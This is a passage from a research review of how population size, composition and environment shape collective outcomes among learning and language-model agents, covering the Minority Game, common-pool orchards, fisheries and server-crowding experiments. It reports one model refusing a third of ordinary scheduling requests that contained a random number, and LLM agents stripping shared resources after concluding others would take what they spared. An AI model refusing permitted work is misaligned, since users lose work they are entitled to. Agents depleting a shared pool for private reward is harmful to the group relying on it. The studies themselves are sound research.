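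The shape of the curve matters as much as its slope. Crawley and Tanaka repeat the example with different assumptions about pooled work, holding the gain at 0.035 and leaving the success rate at 16 agents unchanged.

| Pooled work as N rises | Sizes at which the population grows |
|---|---|
| Proportional to N | Above 463 |
| Proportional to N^0.72 | Above 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above 550 |
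| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between 761 and 2,610 |

Up to 16 agents, the curves for the last two rows are almost identical to the curve for the first row. If work levels off and the gain is 0.025, no population grows, although the simple formula gives a threshold of 1,780.

There is very little data for choosing between these curves. OpenAI published success rates for its GPT-5.6 Sol model with 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software-security benchmark and a web-search benchmark, neither of which measures whether a population can add to itself. Depending on how much reasoning effort each agent used, the fitted gains ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 on the security benchmark and from 0.11 to 0.33 on the search benchmark. In the worked example, raising the gain from 0.025 to 0.069 would lower the critical size from 1,780 to 88. Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating from three points,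 though some deployed groups are already far larger than 16, as a later section describes.

The model also holds composition fixed as N changes and assumes that each member's risk of loss does not depend on population size. However, a large group may be easier to detect, which could raise that risk. If losses rose from 10% to 12% per interval, break-even would rise to 0.24 and the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,000. The model assumes constant additions per member too, so resources never run short.

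The equation describes the average population, which is a poor guide to a typical run here because every member shares the same success or failure. With the losses and additions above, the population multiplies by 1.4 after a success and by 0.9 after a failure. When p is 0.20, the average stays level, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. But a run with the expected one success in five intervals ends at 1.4 × 0.9⁴ = 0.92 of its starting size. A few lucky runs keep the average level while most decline. Typical runs grow only when p exceeds about 0.24, which requires about 1,900 agents.

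### Environment relative to size: the Minority Game

The Minority Game has both a proxy and an outcome, and physicists have solved it exactly for very large populations. Challet and Zhang introduced it in 1997 in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In each round, an odd number N of agents choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side each win a point. As with Johnson's seven agents and their shared resource, an agent does well by doing what most others do not.

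All agents can see which side won in each of the last m rounds, which gives 2^m possible histories. A strategy is a table that assigns a side to each history. Each agent receives two random strategies at the start, keeps a running score of how often each would have picked the winning side, and plays the one with the higher score. This score is the proxy reward. The intended outcome is the total number of points awarded, which equals the size of the smaller side. This total is highest when the two sides are almost equal, so the standard deviation σ of the number of agents on one side measures the waste.

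Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated populations of 11 to 1,001 agents (N) with different memory lengths (m). When they plotted σ²/N, a measure of fluctuations, against 2^m/N, the results for all population sizes fell on nearly the same curve. When 2^m/N is high, the agents do about as well as if they tossed coins. As the ratio falls, they begin to coordinate, and the fluctuations drop to a minimum below the coin-tossing level. As the ratio falls further, the fluctuations rise steeply to well above that level. For a fixed memory length, σ grows in proportion to √N at ratios above the minimum point and in proportion to N at ratios below it.

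The waste at low ratios comes from crowding. The first time a particular history occurs, the agents have no reason to prefer either side and split almost evenly. If side 1 wins, every strategy that picks side 1 for this history gains a point, so the next time the history occurs, any agent with at least one such strategy tends to use it. A random strategy picks side 1 half the time, so three quarters of agents have at least one that does. They crowd onto side 1 and lose. The strategies that pick side 0 then gain a point, the scores are level again, and the cycle restarts.

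With 101 agents, agents choosing by coin toss together earn about 46 points a round on average, while the cycle alternates between roughly 46 and 25 points, for an average of about 36. When there are few histories and many agents, one result moves a large share of the population together. With many more histories than agents, a strategy's score combines results from many situations, so a single result changes few agents' choices. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* accordingly places the change where the number of histories is of the same order as the number of agents.

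In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina derived the boundary for a very large population. They replaced the history with a signal drawn at random from P possible states of the world, which makes P an environment parameter. They noted that simulations with real histories behave the same way. The boundary is at P/N = 0.3374, where the fluctuations have a sharp minimum.

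Their derivation also shows that the agents' learning minimises predictability, the extent to which the signal reveals which side will win, rather than the agents' total losses. Predictability reaches zero at the boundary and stays there at lower ratios, so the agents' strategies have no information left to exploit, while the losses keep growing.

The calculation suggests that the losses come from the proxy agents use for their reward, rather than from self-interest. Each agent scores its unused strategy as if switching to it would leave the result unchanged, although its own choice affects that result. When Challet and colleagues corrected the scores for this, the population reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the fluctuations, and with them the losses, were far smaller. The relative correction to a score is only of order 1/√N, but the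 error is repeated over every state, so it has a large effect on the population, especially below the boundary.

Estimates of the boundary's exact location differ. Savit and colleagues found the minimum near a ratio of 0.5 in their simulations, and *Percolation and depinning transitions in cut-and-paste models of adaptation* gives about 0.45. With 64 histories, these ratios put the boundary at 128 and 142 agents, compared with 190 from the exact result. The number of strategies per agent has a larger effect. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* gives a critical ratio of about S/2 − 0.66 for S strategies. Going from two strategies to three raises the ratio from 0.34 to 0.84 and lowers the boundary from 190 agents to 76.

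A population that has just crossed the boundary can also still do better than chance. With 101 agents and a memory of 5, a ratio of 0.32, Savit and colleagues found that the agents had used up all the information available to their strategies, yet the fluctuations were still smaller than if the agents had chosen by coin toss. A tester who used coin tossing as the standard would report a failure only at a lower ratio. Results also vary more between runs below the minimum, because they depend on which strategies the agents happened to receive. Savit and colleagues used 32 runs for each memory length at this population size.

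These results assume that agents keep the strategies they start with. *Evolution in Minority Games I* reports that the results change substantially when selection can replace strategies during play. The sequel, *Evolution in Minority Games II*, finds that a scaling curve still exists, but with a different shape. The ratio is therefore a more reliable guide than the specific value of 0.34 when agents can learn new strategies.

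### Composition: human work and AI use

Changing the mix of agents can make private reward diverge from the common good even when the population is too large for any individual to affect the outcome. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model people who work in pairs and share the product. Each person does the work, does nothing, or has an AI system do it. People copy those who earn more, so the individual payoff is the proxy reward. The intended outcome is social welfare, defined as the average payoff.

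Human work adds b/2 to the payoff of each partner and costs the worker c_h. AI work adds a/2 to each partner and costs the user c_a, which is less than c_h. Doing nothing costs and adds nothing. The quality of AI work falls as more people use it, because AI systems train on a growing share of their own output, a process known as model collapse. In the simplest version

a = b − dx

where x is the share of people who use AI and d is the strength of the collapse.

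Consider a task that people would do without AI, which requires b > 2c_h. If d is large enough, the population settles into a stable mixture of human workers and AI users, who must then earn the same. Whatever their partner does adds the same amount to either payoff, so the comparison reduces to b/2 − c_h = a/2 − c_a, or

b − a = 2(c_h − c_a)

The theorem is that this mixture always has lower welfare than a population in which everyone works. The proof needs only this condition. Someone who switches to AI saves c_h − c_a but reduces the value of the joint product, summed over both partners, by b − a. At the equilibrium this reduction is exactly twice the saving. The user bears half of it, which cancels the saving, and the partner bears the other half for nothing in return. With a share x of people using AI, average welfare changes by

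ΔS = −x(c_h − c_a)

which is always negative. The straight-line formula for a is not essential: the proof works for any smooth curve that falls at the point where the two payoffs are equal.

Baumann and colleagues illustrate this case with b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and d = 2. With these values, the quality gap must be 2 × 0.5 = 1, so half of the population uses AI. The table shows the population as it approaches that share.

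| Share using AI | Human worker's payoff | AI user's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 1/8 | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 1/4 | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| 3/8 | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.41 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

AI use has a higher payoff than human work while fewer than half of people use AI, so people keep switching. The average payoff peaks when an eighth of them use AI. Beyond that share, each further switch raises the switcher's payoff but lowers the average. A tester who fixed the share at 10% or 20% would see a small gain from AI and might approve it, but a population free to adapt would move on to 50%. A sweep over composition should therefore include runs in which agents can change type.

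The theorem covers only the stable mixture. When collapse is weaker, everyone uses AI, and welfare changes by c_h − c_a − d. In the example, welfare rises by 0.1 when d = 0.4 and falls by 0.3 when d = 0.8. It drops below the baseline once d exceeds 0.5, but behaviour changes only above d = 1, when the mixture appears. The Minority Game also has separate thresholds for these two changes. For tasks that nobody would do without AI, the model predicts a gain even when collapse is strong.

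Baumann and colleagues also find that tasks interact when people divide their time between one that AI improves and one that it harms, and out of habit use the same approach for both. With their parameters, AI lowers welfare by 0.12 if people spend all their time on the harmed task. The loss grows to 0.75 as time on the improved task rises to 56%, because the easier task draws more people into using AI for both. Above 62.5%, AI instead raises welfare by 0.80, since without it people would stop working altogether. Testing each task separately would miss both the growing loss and the switch to a gain.

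The loss depends on the partners sharing the benefit equally. If each person kept the full value of their own work, they would also bear the full effect of lower quality, and the mixture would be exactly as good as all-human work. The model also assumes an infinite population in which anyone may meet anyone, equal costs for everybody, and a collapse that responds to current AI use without delay. Baumann and colleagues do not measure d for any real task, and say that its course is difficult to quantify.

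### Chance and bias as populations grow

Chance may decide an outcome in a small group that a slight bias would decide in a large one. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) models agents that have to agree on a name. Each agent holds a probability for every possible name. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker draws a name from its probabilities, and a randomly chosen listener shifts its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that name. The agents receive no reward and no name is correct, so the study measures neither a proxy nor an intended outcome.

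Even without any bias, the population tends towards agreement, since a name that happens to come up early makes listeners more likely to repeat it. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift. Now let speakers have a slight bias h towards one of two names, and let each message contain w samples. The probability that the favoured name wins is approximately

P(win) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), with Γ = wNh/α

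Chance dominates when Γ is well below 1, and bias dominates when Γ is well above 1. The crossover is at a population of about α/(w|h|). Larger populations and longer messages average out the noise. Faster adaptation gives each random message more influence, so the same bias has less effect on the outcome.

For example, let h = 0.01, α = 0.2 and w = 1, which puts the crossover at 20 agents. In a group of 8, the favoured name wins about 60% of the time, and a tester would need around 200 runs to distinguish this from a fair coin. Five runs at that size would probably suggest that the outcome is random, but in a group of 100 the favoured name wins more than 99% of the time.

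Tanaka observed this pattern with GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". With 8 agents the winner varied from run to run, and with 800 "Cat" always won. He tested the model's scaling laws with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 in populations of N = 2 to 32, with five trials for each size and LLM. As predicted, the early drift towards agreement per interaction fell roughly as 1/N², and the interactions needed for consensus grew roughly as N². These tests support the account of drift more directly than the crossover formula, which rests on far fewer data points.

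The model treats all agents as identical, lets any pair interact and keeps the bias h constant. A later version, *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, is limited to choices between nearly equal options where no external reward or correct answer favours one. A constant h also doesn't allow for biases that interaction creates or reverses, which Flint et al. (2026) report in groups of language models in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. The section on conventions covers their work, the mean-field theory of naming games and the equation for how many stubborn agents can tip a naming game.

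### Choosing a ratio to sweep

Each boundary lies at a particular value of a ratio that combines several factors, so a tester can sweep over the ratio once instead of sweeping over each factor separately.

| Model | Ratio to vary | Predicted boundary | Needed from the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawley and Tanaka | κp(N)/μ | 1 | How success rises with N |
| Minority Game | 2^m/N | About 0.34 with two strategies | How many situations agents tell apart |
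| Baumann and colleagues, tasks people would do anyway | d/(c_h − c_a) | 1 for lower welfare, 2 for a stable mixture | How quality falls with AI use |
| Tanaka | wN\|h\|/α | About 1 | The bias and the speed of adaptation |

The last column is the hard part because a language-model agent has no fixed memory of m rounds and no table of strategies. The tester has to find a substitute for 2^m, such as the number of distinct signals to which the agents respond differently. The value 0.34 is then only a rough guide, so a sensible sweep would vary the ratio in multiplicative steps from perhaps a tenth of the predicted boundary to ten times it.

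Before relying on the ratio, the tester can compare two populations of different sizes that share it. In the Minority Game, 101 agents with 64 histories should have about the same σ²/N as 1,617 agents with 1,024 histories, because 2^m/N is 0.63 in both. If two such configurations give clearly different results in a real system, some other factor matters and the predicted boundary is unreliable. If they agree, the tester can use small populations in place of large ones at the same ratio. Agreement on one side of a predicted boundary does not establish that the boundary exists, so the tester also needs runs on the other side.

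## Experiments with agents sharing a limited resource

The boundaries in these models follow from assumed rules of behaviour, whereas experiments use agents that learn or reason for themselves. Most experiments use a common-pool resource, a shared stock such as fish or water where whatever one agent takes leaves less for everyone. The proxy reward is usually an agent's own harvest, while the intended outcome is a lasting stock or a large total harvest for the group.

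### Learning to harvest apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents to collect apples on a grid. Each apple earned a reward of 1 and reappeared after a fixed time. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily removed its rival from the game. Firing earned no reward, so its only use was to keep the rival away from the apples. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to return and how long a hit kept the rival out. At one extreme, apples returned faster than a single agent could gather them.

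After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and seldom elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression but did not name an intended outcome. When they made peaceful and aggressive policies play each other, most of the settings that produced a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas: aggression earned an agent more whatever its rival did, but two aggressive agents earned less than two peaceful ones. In those settings, two agents that each maximize their own reward do not maximize their total harvest.

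The agents' own properties mattered too, but their effect depended on the environment. When apples were very abundant, no agents learned to attack. Otherwise, agents that gave more weight to the future were more aggressive. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in the apple game and more cooperative in a second game, where two wolves hunt together or alone. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks learning the harder skill in each game, which was aiming a beam rather than picking apples in the first and hunting together rather than alone in the second.

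Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in an orchard that they could strip bare. At each step, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.1 if more than four apples remain within two squares, 0.05 if three or four remain, 0.01 if one or two remain, and zero if none remain. If agents pick a patch clean, it stays empty until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps.

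Each agent learned only from the apples it collected itself. Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures for the group: efficiency (apples collected per step), equality (how evenly agents shared the apples), sustainability (the average time at which agents collected apples, which is early if the orchard dies) and peace (the average number of agents not in a time-out after being hit by the beam).

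Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and the orchard stayed healthy. They then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the orchard about halfway through an episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to hit each other with the beam, which removes the agent it hits for 25 steps. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment. In runs without the beam, the final policies were much less sustainable.

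Checking only how skilfully each agent found apples would have missed the collapse, which showed up in efficiency, the sum of the agents' rewards. What benefits one agent, given what the others do, differs from what benefits them all.

Perolat and colleagues also varied the population's composition, from twelve beam users to none. After 3,000 episodes, beam users always earned more than non-users, so every agent had a reason to use the beam. However, the average reward was highest with five beam users and seven non-users. After only 500 episodes, each switch from using the beam to not using it lowered the other agents' rewards. The best mix therefore depended on how long the agents had trained.

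A single agent learned to harvest sustainably, which suggests that sustainable harvesting breaks down somewhere between one agent and twelve. But the single agent had a smaller map, so the comparison changes the environment as well as the population size.

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) later varied training conditions in four games, including a six-player orchard with similar regrowth. They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 maps, and separately drew the players from pools of 1, 2, 4 or 8 learning agents (up to 16 for capture the flag). Pool size measures the variety of partners an agent meets rather than N, which was always six in the orchard. Training on more maps narrowed the gap in performance between familiar and new maps in all four games, almost to zero at about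 1,000 maps. A larger pool improved results in the cooking game and capture the flag but did not change rewards in the orchard. They measured performance by reward or wins, with no separate outcome, so their results cannot show divergence.

In one test, they placed a single agent, like a newcomer, with five from a different training run. In the orchard, the newcomer earned the most when it had trained on one map and its companions on 10,000, and the least when it had trained on 10,000 and its companions on one. Its reward therefore depended on its companions as well as on its own training.

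Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, studied a water tank with four agents, each controlling one valve. An agent's proxy reward was the water it supplied, in some versions with a share of its neighbours' rewards added. Pretorius and colleagues varied the refill rate to produce restrained and greedy policies, then compared the incentives under seven learning algorithms. In most systems the equilibrium was worse for the group than cooperation. The exception was NeurComm, an algorithm whose agents exchange messages. When the NeurComm agents' rewards included a share of their neighbours' rewards, cooperation was best for each agent and for the system.

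The tank also shows how a designer can remove the effect of N by accident. Each open valve passes 0.1/N units per step, so with all the valves open, four agents drain 0.1 units per step and forty would drain the same. If the tank refills by at least 0.1 units per step, it never runs dry, however many agents there are.

### The orchard with language models

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the orchard for language models and hides its rules. Apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness. The rules set what each combination is worth and how fast it regrows, and there are about 60 million possible versions of them. Teams of five agents play the same version five times, each for up to 400 steps. The agents cannot communicate, and they see only their own rewards, but they keep notes between plays.

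None of the eight models kept an orchard alive for a full play. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest because its agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. It ranked first on both the proxy (an agent's own reward) and the outcome (the orchard's lifetime). Its orchards lasted longest on the second play. From the third play on, they died sooner, and almost all of its agents had concluded that others would take any apples they spared.

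Guo and colleagues then gave each of the five agents a different model. With only one Opus agent, the orchard died as quickly as those of the weaker models, and the Opus agent's reward fell to their level. The mixed team did better in a second game, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river and cleaning brings no reward. The Opus agent kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and the team collected more apples than every single-model team except the all-Opus one. But the Opus agent earned far less than it had in the all-Opus team, and the agents that cleaned least earned the most. A tester who chose the best agent in the mixed team by individual reward would have chosen one that did little of the cleaning.

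The same change of composition had opposite effects in the two environments because one agent can clean a river for everyone but cannot stop four others from picking apples. Guo and colleagues tested three of the tens of millions of versions of each game and averaged the results, so their experiments give little evidence about the environment's effect and do not show which rules mattered. They also did not test teams with two, three or four Opus agents, where a tipping fraction might lie.

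### Seven small models at six capacities

Johnson used his overload game to ask whether more sophisticated agents share a resource better. His seven agents run six small language models (one of them twice) of 124 to 410 million parameters. In each round, an agent's model reads how many agents tried the resource in each of the last ten rounds and predicts the next number. Separate code, which knows the capacity C, turns this prediction into q, the probability that demand will stay within capacity. The agent then tries the resource with probability

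pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and one with p = 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Models | Agents adjust p from experience | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

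Johnson simulated levels 3 to 5 at every capacity from 1 to 6, with 20 random seeds of 500 rounds each, and calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically. With room for fewer than four agents, level 1 overloaded the resource least and level 2 most. With room for four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overload fell almost to zero. The five curves crossed where the ratio of capacity to number of agents (C/N) was near 0.5. Johnson found the crossover at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

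Compared with level 1, learning and model diversity raised overload under scarcity and lowered it under abundance, but their effects were not additive. Under scarcity, identical learners had the most overload because up to seven of them could move together, so making a learning population more diverse reduced its overload.

At level 5, agents leave a group that serves them badly and join others with similar dispositions. They usually ended up in two opposed groups of three, with one loner. Such groups limit how many agents move together, which helps when the resource is scarce, but they keep demand from spreading evenly when it is plentiful. With 15 agents, grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at C/N = 0.67.

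Individual reward and the collective outcome diverged most at C = 1. At level 5, the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, while the system overloaded in 91.5%. An agent wins an overloaded round by holding back, and only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so the followers must have won at least 75.7% of all rounds by staying away from a resource that others were overloading. Because they benefited from the overloads without causing most of them, ranking agents by win rate would not identify the ones responsible.

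Two features of the design limit how far the value of 0.5 generalizes. First, every Level 1 agent tries the resource at random with probability C/N. By the binomial distribution, seven such agents overload it in 26% of rounds at C = 1 and in 32% to 36% at capacities from 2 to 6. This rate is nearly constant, and the curves of the learning populations cross it as capacity rises. Second, Level 1 requires agents set to the correct ratio. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap firmware, but this works only if the firmware is set to that ratio.

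The other feature is the spread of dispositions, which start evenly spaced from 0 to 1 at levels 4 and 5, with an average of 0.5. If all the models make the same forecast q, the average probability of trying the resource is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5, whatever the forecast or the capacity. Expected demand therefore starts at about half the population, which is too much for a capacity below half but fits within a larger one. Learning can change this, but Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stayed around three to four agents even when there was room for more. The crossover might be elsewhere in a population of mostly followers. Random starting dispositions gave the same pattern, but they would also average about 0.5 if drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

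The agents are also very simple. Their models only continue a series of digits and aren't told about a resource or a goal. The grouping rule is part of the surrounding code, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), language-model agents could talk to each other and decided whether to visit a bar that might be crowded. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), these 20 agents did form social groups by themselves, and attendance settled slightly above capacity. If demand follows capacity in this way, there is no obvious reason for a crossover at half the population.

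*Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, by Mori and Johnson, is also the companion test with large commercial models. They put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same game, and Johnson reports that the larger, more capable models did worse. This weakens the objection that overload is peculiar to tiny models. However, the test still uses the same game, and all three models are older than those Guo and colleagues tested.

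### Correct information that crowds one server

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested agents sharing a resource whose capacity rises. Sixteen agents each have one job to complete within four rounds, on server A or server B. A is down for the first two rounds and can then process six jobs a round, while B can always process two. The status report is two rounds old, so it still shows A as down after A has recovered.

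Agents first have to discover the recovery. A 69-word note that A might recover reduced missed deadlines by 29.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 36.5 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with a similarly long reminder of the existing rules. The next problem is sharing the recovered capacity. To isolate it, Ezaki and colleagues fixed the earlier rounds so that nine agents remained for the final one, and showed all nine a record of a job that A had just completed. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

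min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

A coordinated group can complete eight jobs. Identical agents that choose independently can average at most 7.40, which they reach if each chooses A with probability about 0.74. The table gives the average number of jobs completed by 24 groups of each model.

| Model | No record | Shared record | Shared record and a private random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | About 6 |
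| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | About 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

After seeing the record, four of the models sent nearly every job to server A. Gemini's agents used both servers but sent too many jobs to the smaller one. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a random number. Refusals counted as waiting, which explains part of its low figure.

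The private number came with no instructions, yet it helped Sol and Gemini a great deal. To find out why, Ezaki and colleagues gave some groups nine different numbers and others one number that all nine agents shared, using the same set of numbers overall in both conditions. Sol completed 7.25 jobs with different numbers and 5.12 with a shared one, and Gemini completed 7.25 and 5.50. The overall proportion of agents choosing A hardly changed. Different numbers helped because they led agents within a group to choose differently.

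Other remedies were less reliable. Showing agents that nine were competing did not change Haiku's choices, and it moved Luna's in opposite directions under two layouts of the status report. A rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and left the rest free raised Haiku's total from 6.00 to 7.33. It lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of Luna's free agents also went to B. When the rule also sent the rest to A, Sol and Haiku obeyed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, which is above 7.40 only because of the particular numbers drawn.

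This failure differs from the one in the orchard. Each agent's goal was to complete its own job, and the outcome is the total number of jobs completed, so crowding server A helps neither the agent nor the group. If eight others choose A, the ninth agent has a two-in-three chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. The share of agents that act on correct evidence, which an evaluator might use as a proxy for the outcome, fails here. When A could process only three jobs, the shared record raised Luna's use of A from 36.1% to 90.7% and lowered the number of completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75.

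Ezaki and colleagues also derived when crowding matters. With n jobs waiting, h rounds left and capacities a and b, a group that always chooses A loses

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs compared with the best possible result. They changed one factor at a time to test this.

| Jobs waiting | Capacity of A | Rounds left | Predicted loss | Haiku's loss | Luna's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.96 |
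| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luna lost less than predicted at the smaller capacity because some of its agents chose B. The formula is reliable when agents behave identically, but their behaviour was less stable. Without the record, the share of Haiku agents choosing A ranged from 26% to 45% across batches of runs with the same prompt, so a tester comparing two configurations should run them at the same time.

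### Fisheries, pastures and rivers

In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, language-model agents repeatedly harvest a shared resource and talk between harvests. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the standard version, in which five agents all run the same model. It records the total harvest and how long the resource survives, so a tester can compare a proxy with an outcome.

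*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version without conversation that is simple enough to work out by hand. The pool holds at most 100 units. Whatever the agents leave doubles, up to that limit, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. Starting from a full pool, a group of N agents can take 50 units a round indefinitely, or 50/N each, which is about 17 for three agents, 10 for five and 5 for ten. If each agent takes 10 units, a group of five can therefore continue indefinitely, but a group of ten empties the pool in the first round.

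The two measures also diverge at the end of a run. Taking 50 units in each of 12 rounds yields 600, while taking 50 in each of the first 11 and emptying the pool in the last yields 650, so the highest total comes with a collapse. Emptying the pool adds 50 units whatever the run length, which is 8% of the sustainable total over 12 rounds but 50% over two. Agents that know when the run ends therefore have more reason to destroy the resource in a short test, so run length is another environment parameter to vary.

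Several later studies vary one kind of factor. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with three and with five agents, with each team built on one of four models. Its main score is a weighted sum that emphasises survival and low overuse. A combined score is convenient for ranking teams, but it can hide a rise in harvest that reduces survival, so a tester looking for divergence needs the separate measures.

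*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) keeps the number of agents at four and varies how unequally power is divided among them. The shared pool starts at its maximum of $120 and doubles after each harvest, up to that maximum. Agents with equal power kept the pool near the maximum for 12 rounds. The pool collapsed earlier and more often as inequality increased, so changing the population's composition alone was enough to move it from sustaining the resource to depleting it.

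*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) varies regrowth at random in a setting where agents elect leaders who propose harvesting rules. After each harvest, the remaining stock grows by a factor drawn uniformly from 1 to 3. The average factor is 2, but a group that takes half of the stock every time will slowly lose it, because the stock then multiplies by half of the factor each cycle, which has a typical (geometric mean) value of 0.96. The limit on the stock speeds this decline by capping growth in the best cycles. A sweep over average regrowth that leaves out its variability would therefore misplace the boundary between sustainable and unsustainable harvesting.

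Agents can change N themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents manage a fishery, write rules as short programs and vote on them. A rule may expel a member. Fish become scarcer from one setting to the next, and in the scarcest the harvest cannot feed all five agents. Agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including expulsions, but then voted them down. Agents did also sacrifice their peers and themselves. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, the beam relieved the same pressure by temporarily removing agents, without a vote.

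### Population size, capacity or their ratio

Johnson's results at three population sizes allow the clearest comparison. A capacity of five (C = 5) is abundant for seven agents (C/N = 0.71) but scarce for 11 (0.45) or 15 (0.33), and seven agents face scarcity when C = 2. Neither capacity nor population size alone therefore locates the crossover between scarcity and abundance. The ratio C/N locates it at all three sizes, as in the Minority Game, though the doubt about dispositions remains.

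For Ezaki and colleagues' servers, the boundary is where the number of waiting jobs equals the crowded server's capacity per round multiplied by the number of rounds left. A server that handles six jobs per round cannot clear nine jobs in one round, but it can in two. The relevant ratio therefore has to include time. It compares capacity with the demand that agents actually send to a resource, which can differ from N.

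A ratio can locate a boundary without determining how often failure occurs. Suppose agents toss coins as at Johnson's level 1, with C/N held at 0.4. Five agents overload the resource in 32% of rounds, 15 agents in 39% and 100 agents in 46%. Larger groups therefore fail more often, but their typical excess is smaller relative to capacity. The apparent effect of N reverses depending on whether a tester reports only the frequency or only the relative excess.

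The outcome also depends on where the agents gather, even when the number of apples per agent is the same. Apples regrow only near other apples, so twelve agents can permanently deplete one patch while the orchard as a whole still has plenty.

The table shows which factors the main experiments varied.

| Study | Population size | Composition | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | 2 | Network size, weight on the future | Return time of apples and of rivals |
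| Perolat and colleagues | 12, or 1 on a smaller map | 0 to 12 beam users | Walls, density of apples |
| McKee and colleagues | 6 in the orchard | Training pools of 1 to 8 | 1 to 10,000 training maps |
| Pretorius and colleagues | 4 | Seven algorithms, one at a time | Refill rate |
| Guo and colleagues | 5 | Eight single-model teams, one mixed team | Three random versions per game |
| Johnson | 7, 11 and 15 | Five levels of sophistication | Capacity from scarce to abundant |
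| Ezaki and colleagues | 6 or 9 in the final round | Single-model groups | Capacity, rounds left |

Johnson comes closest to varying population size, composition and environment together. His sweeps with 11 and 15 agents cover a range of capacities and compare populations with and without grouping. But he switches learning, diversity and grouping on or off for the whole population, and does not vary the share of one type of agent. Perolat and colleagues did vary a share, but kept the population size fixed. The missing experiment would vary the number of restrained agents in an orchard from none to all, and repeat this for several population sizes and regrowth rates. It could show whether two Opus agents in a team of five would have saved the orchard that one could not, and whether ten in a team of 25 would do the same.

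## Experiments with language models settling on a convention or opinion

Some tasks reward agents for matching one another, for example by agreeing on a file format or a name. Any shared choice earns the full reward, so the reward can't be used to predict which one the group will make. In experiments with language models, the group's choice depended on the model, the number of agents and their starting state.

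### A naming game with two words

Flint et al. used the naming game, a standard model of how a population agrees on a word without a leader. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "man" or "woman". Both gain 100 points if they pick the same word and lose 50 if they do not. The prompt tells an agent to maximise its own points and lists the words and points from its last five interactions, but does not mention a population.

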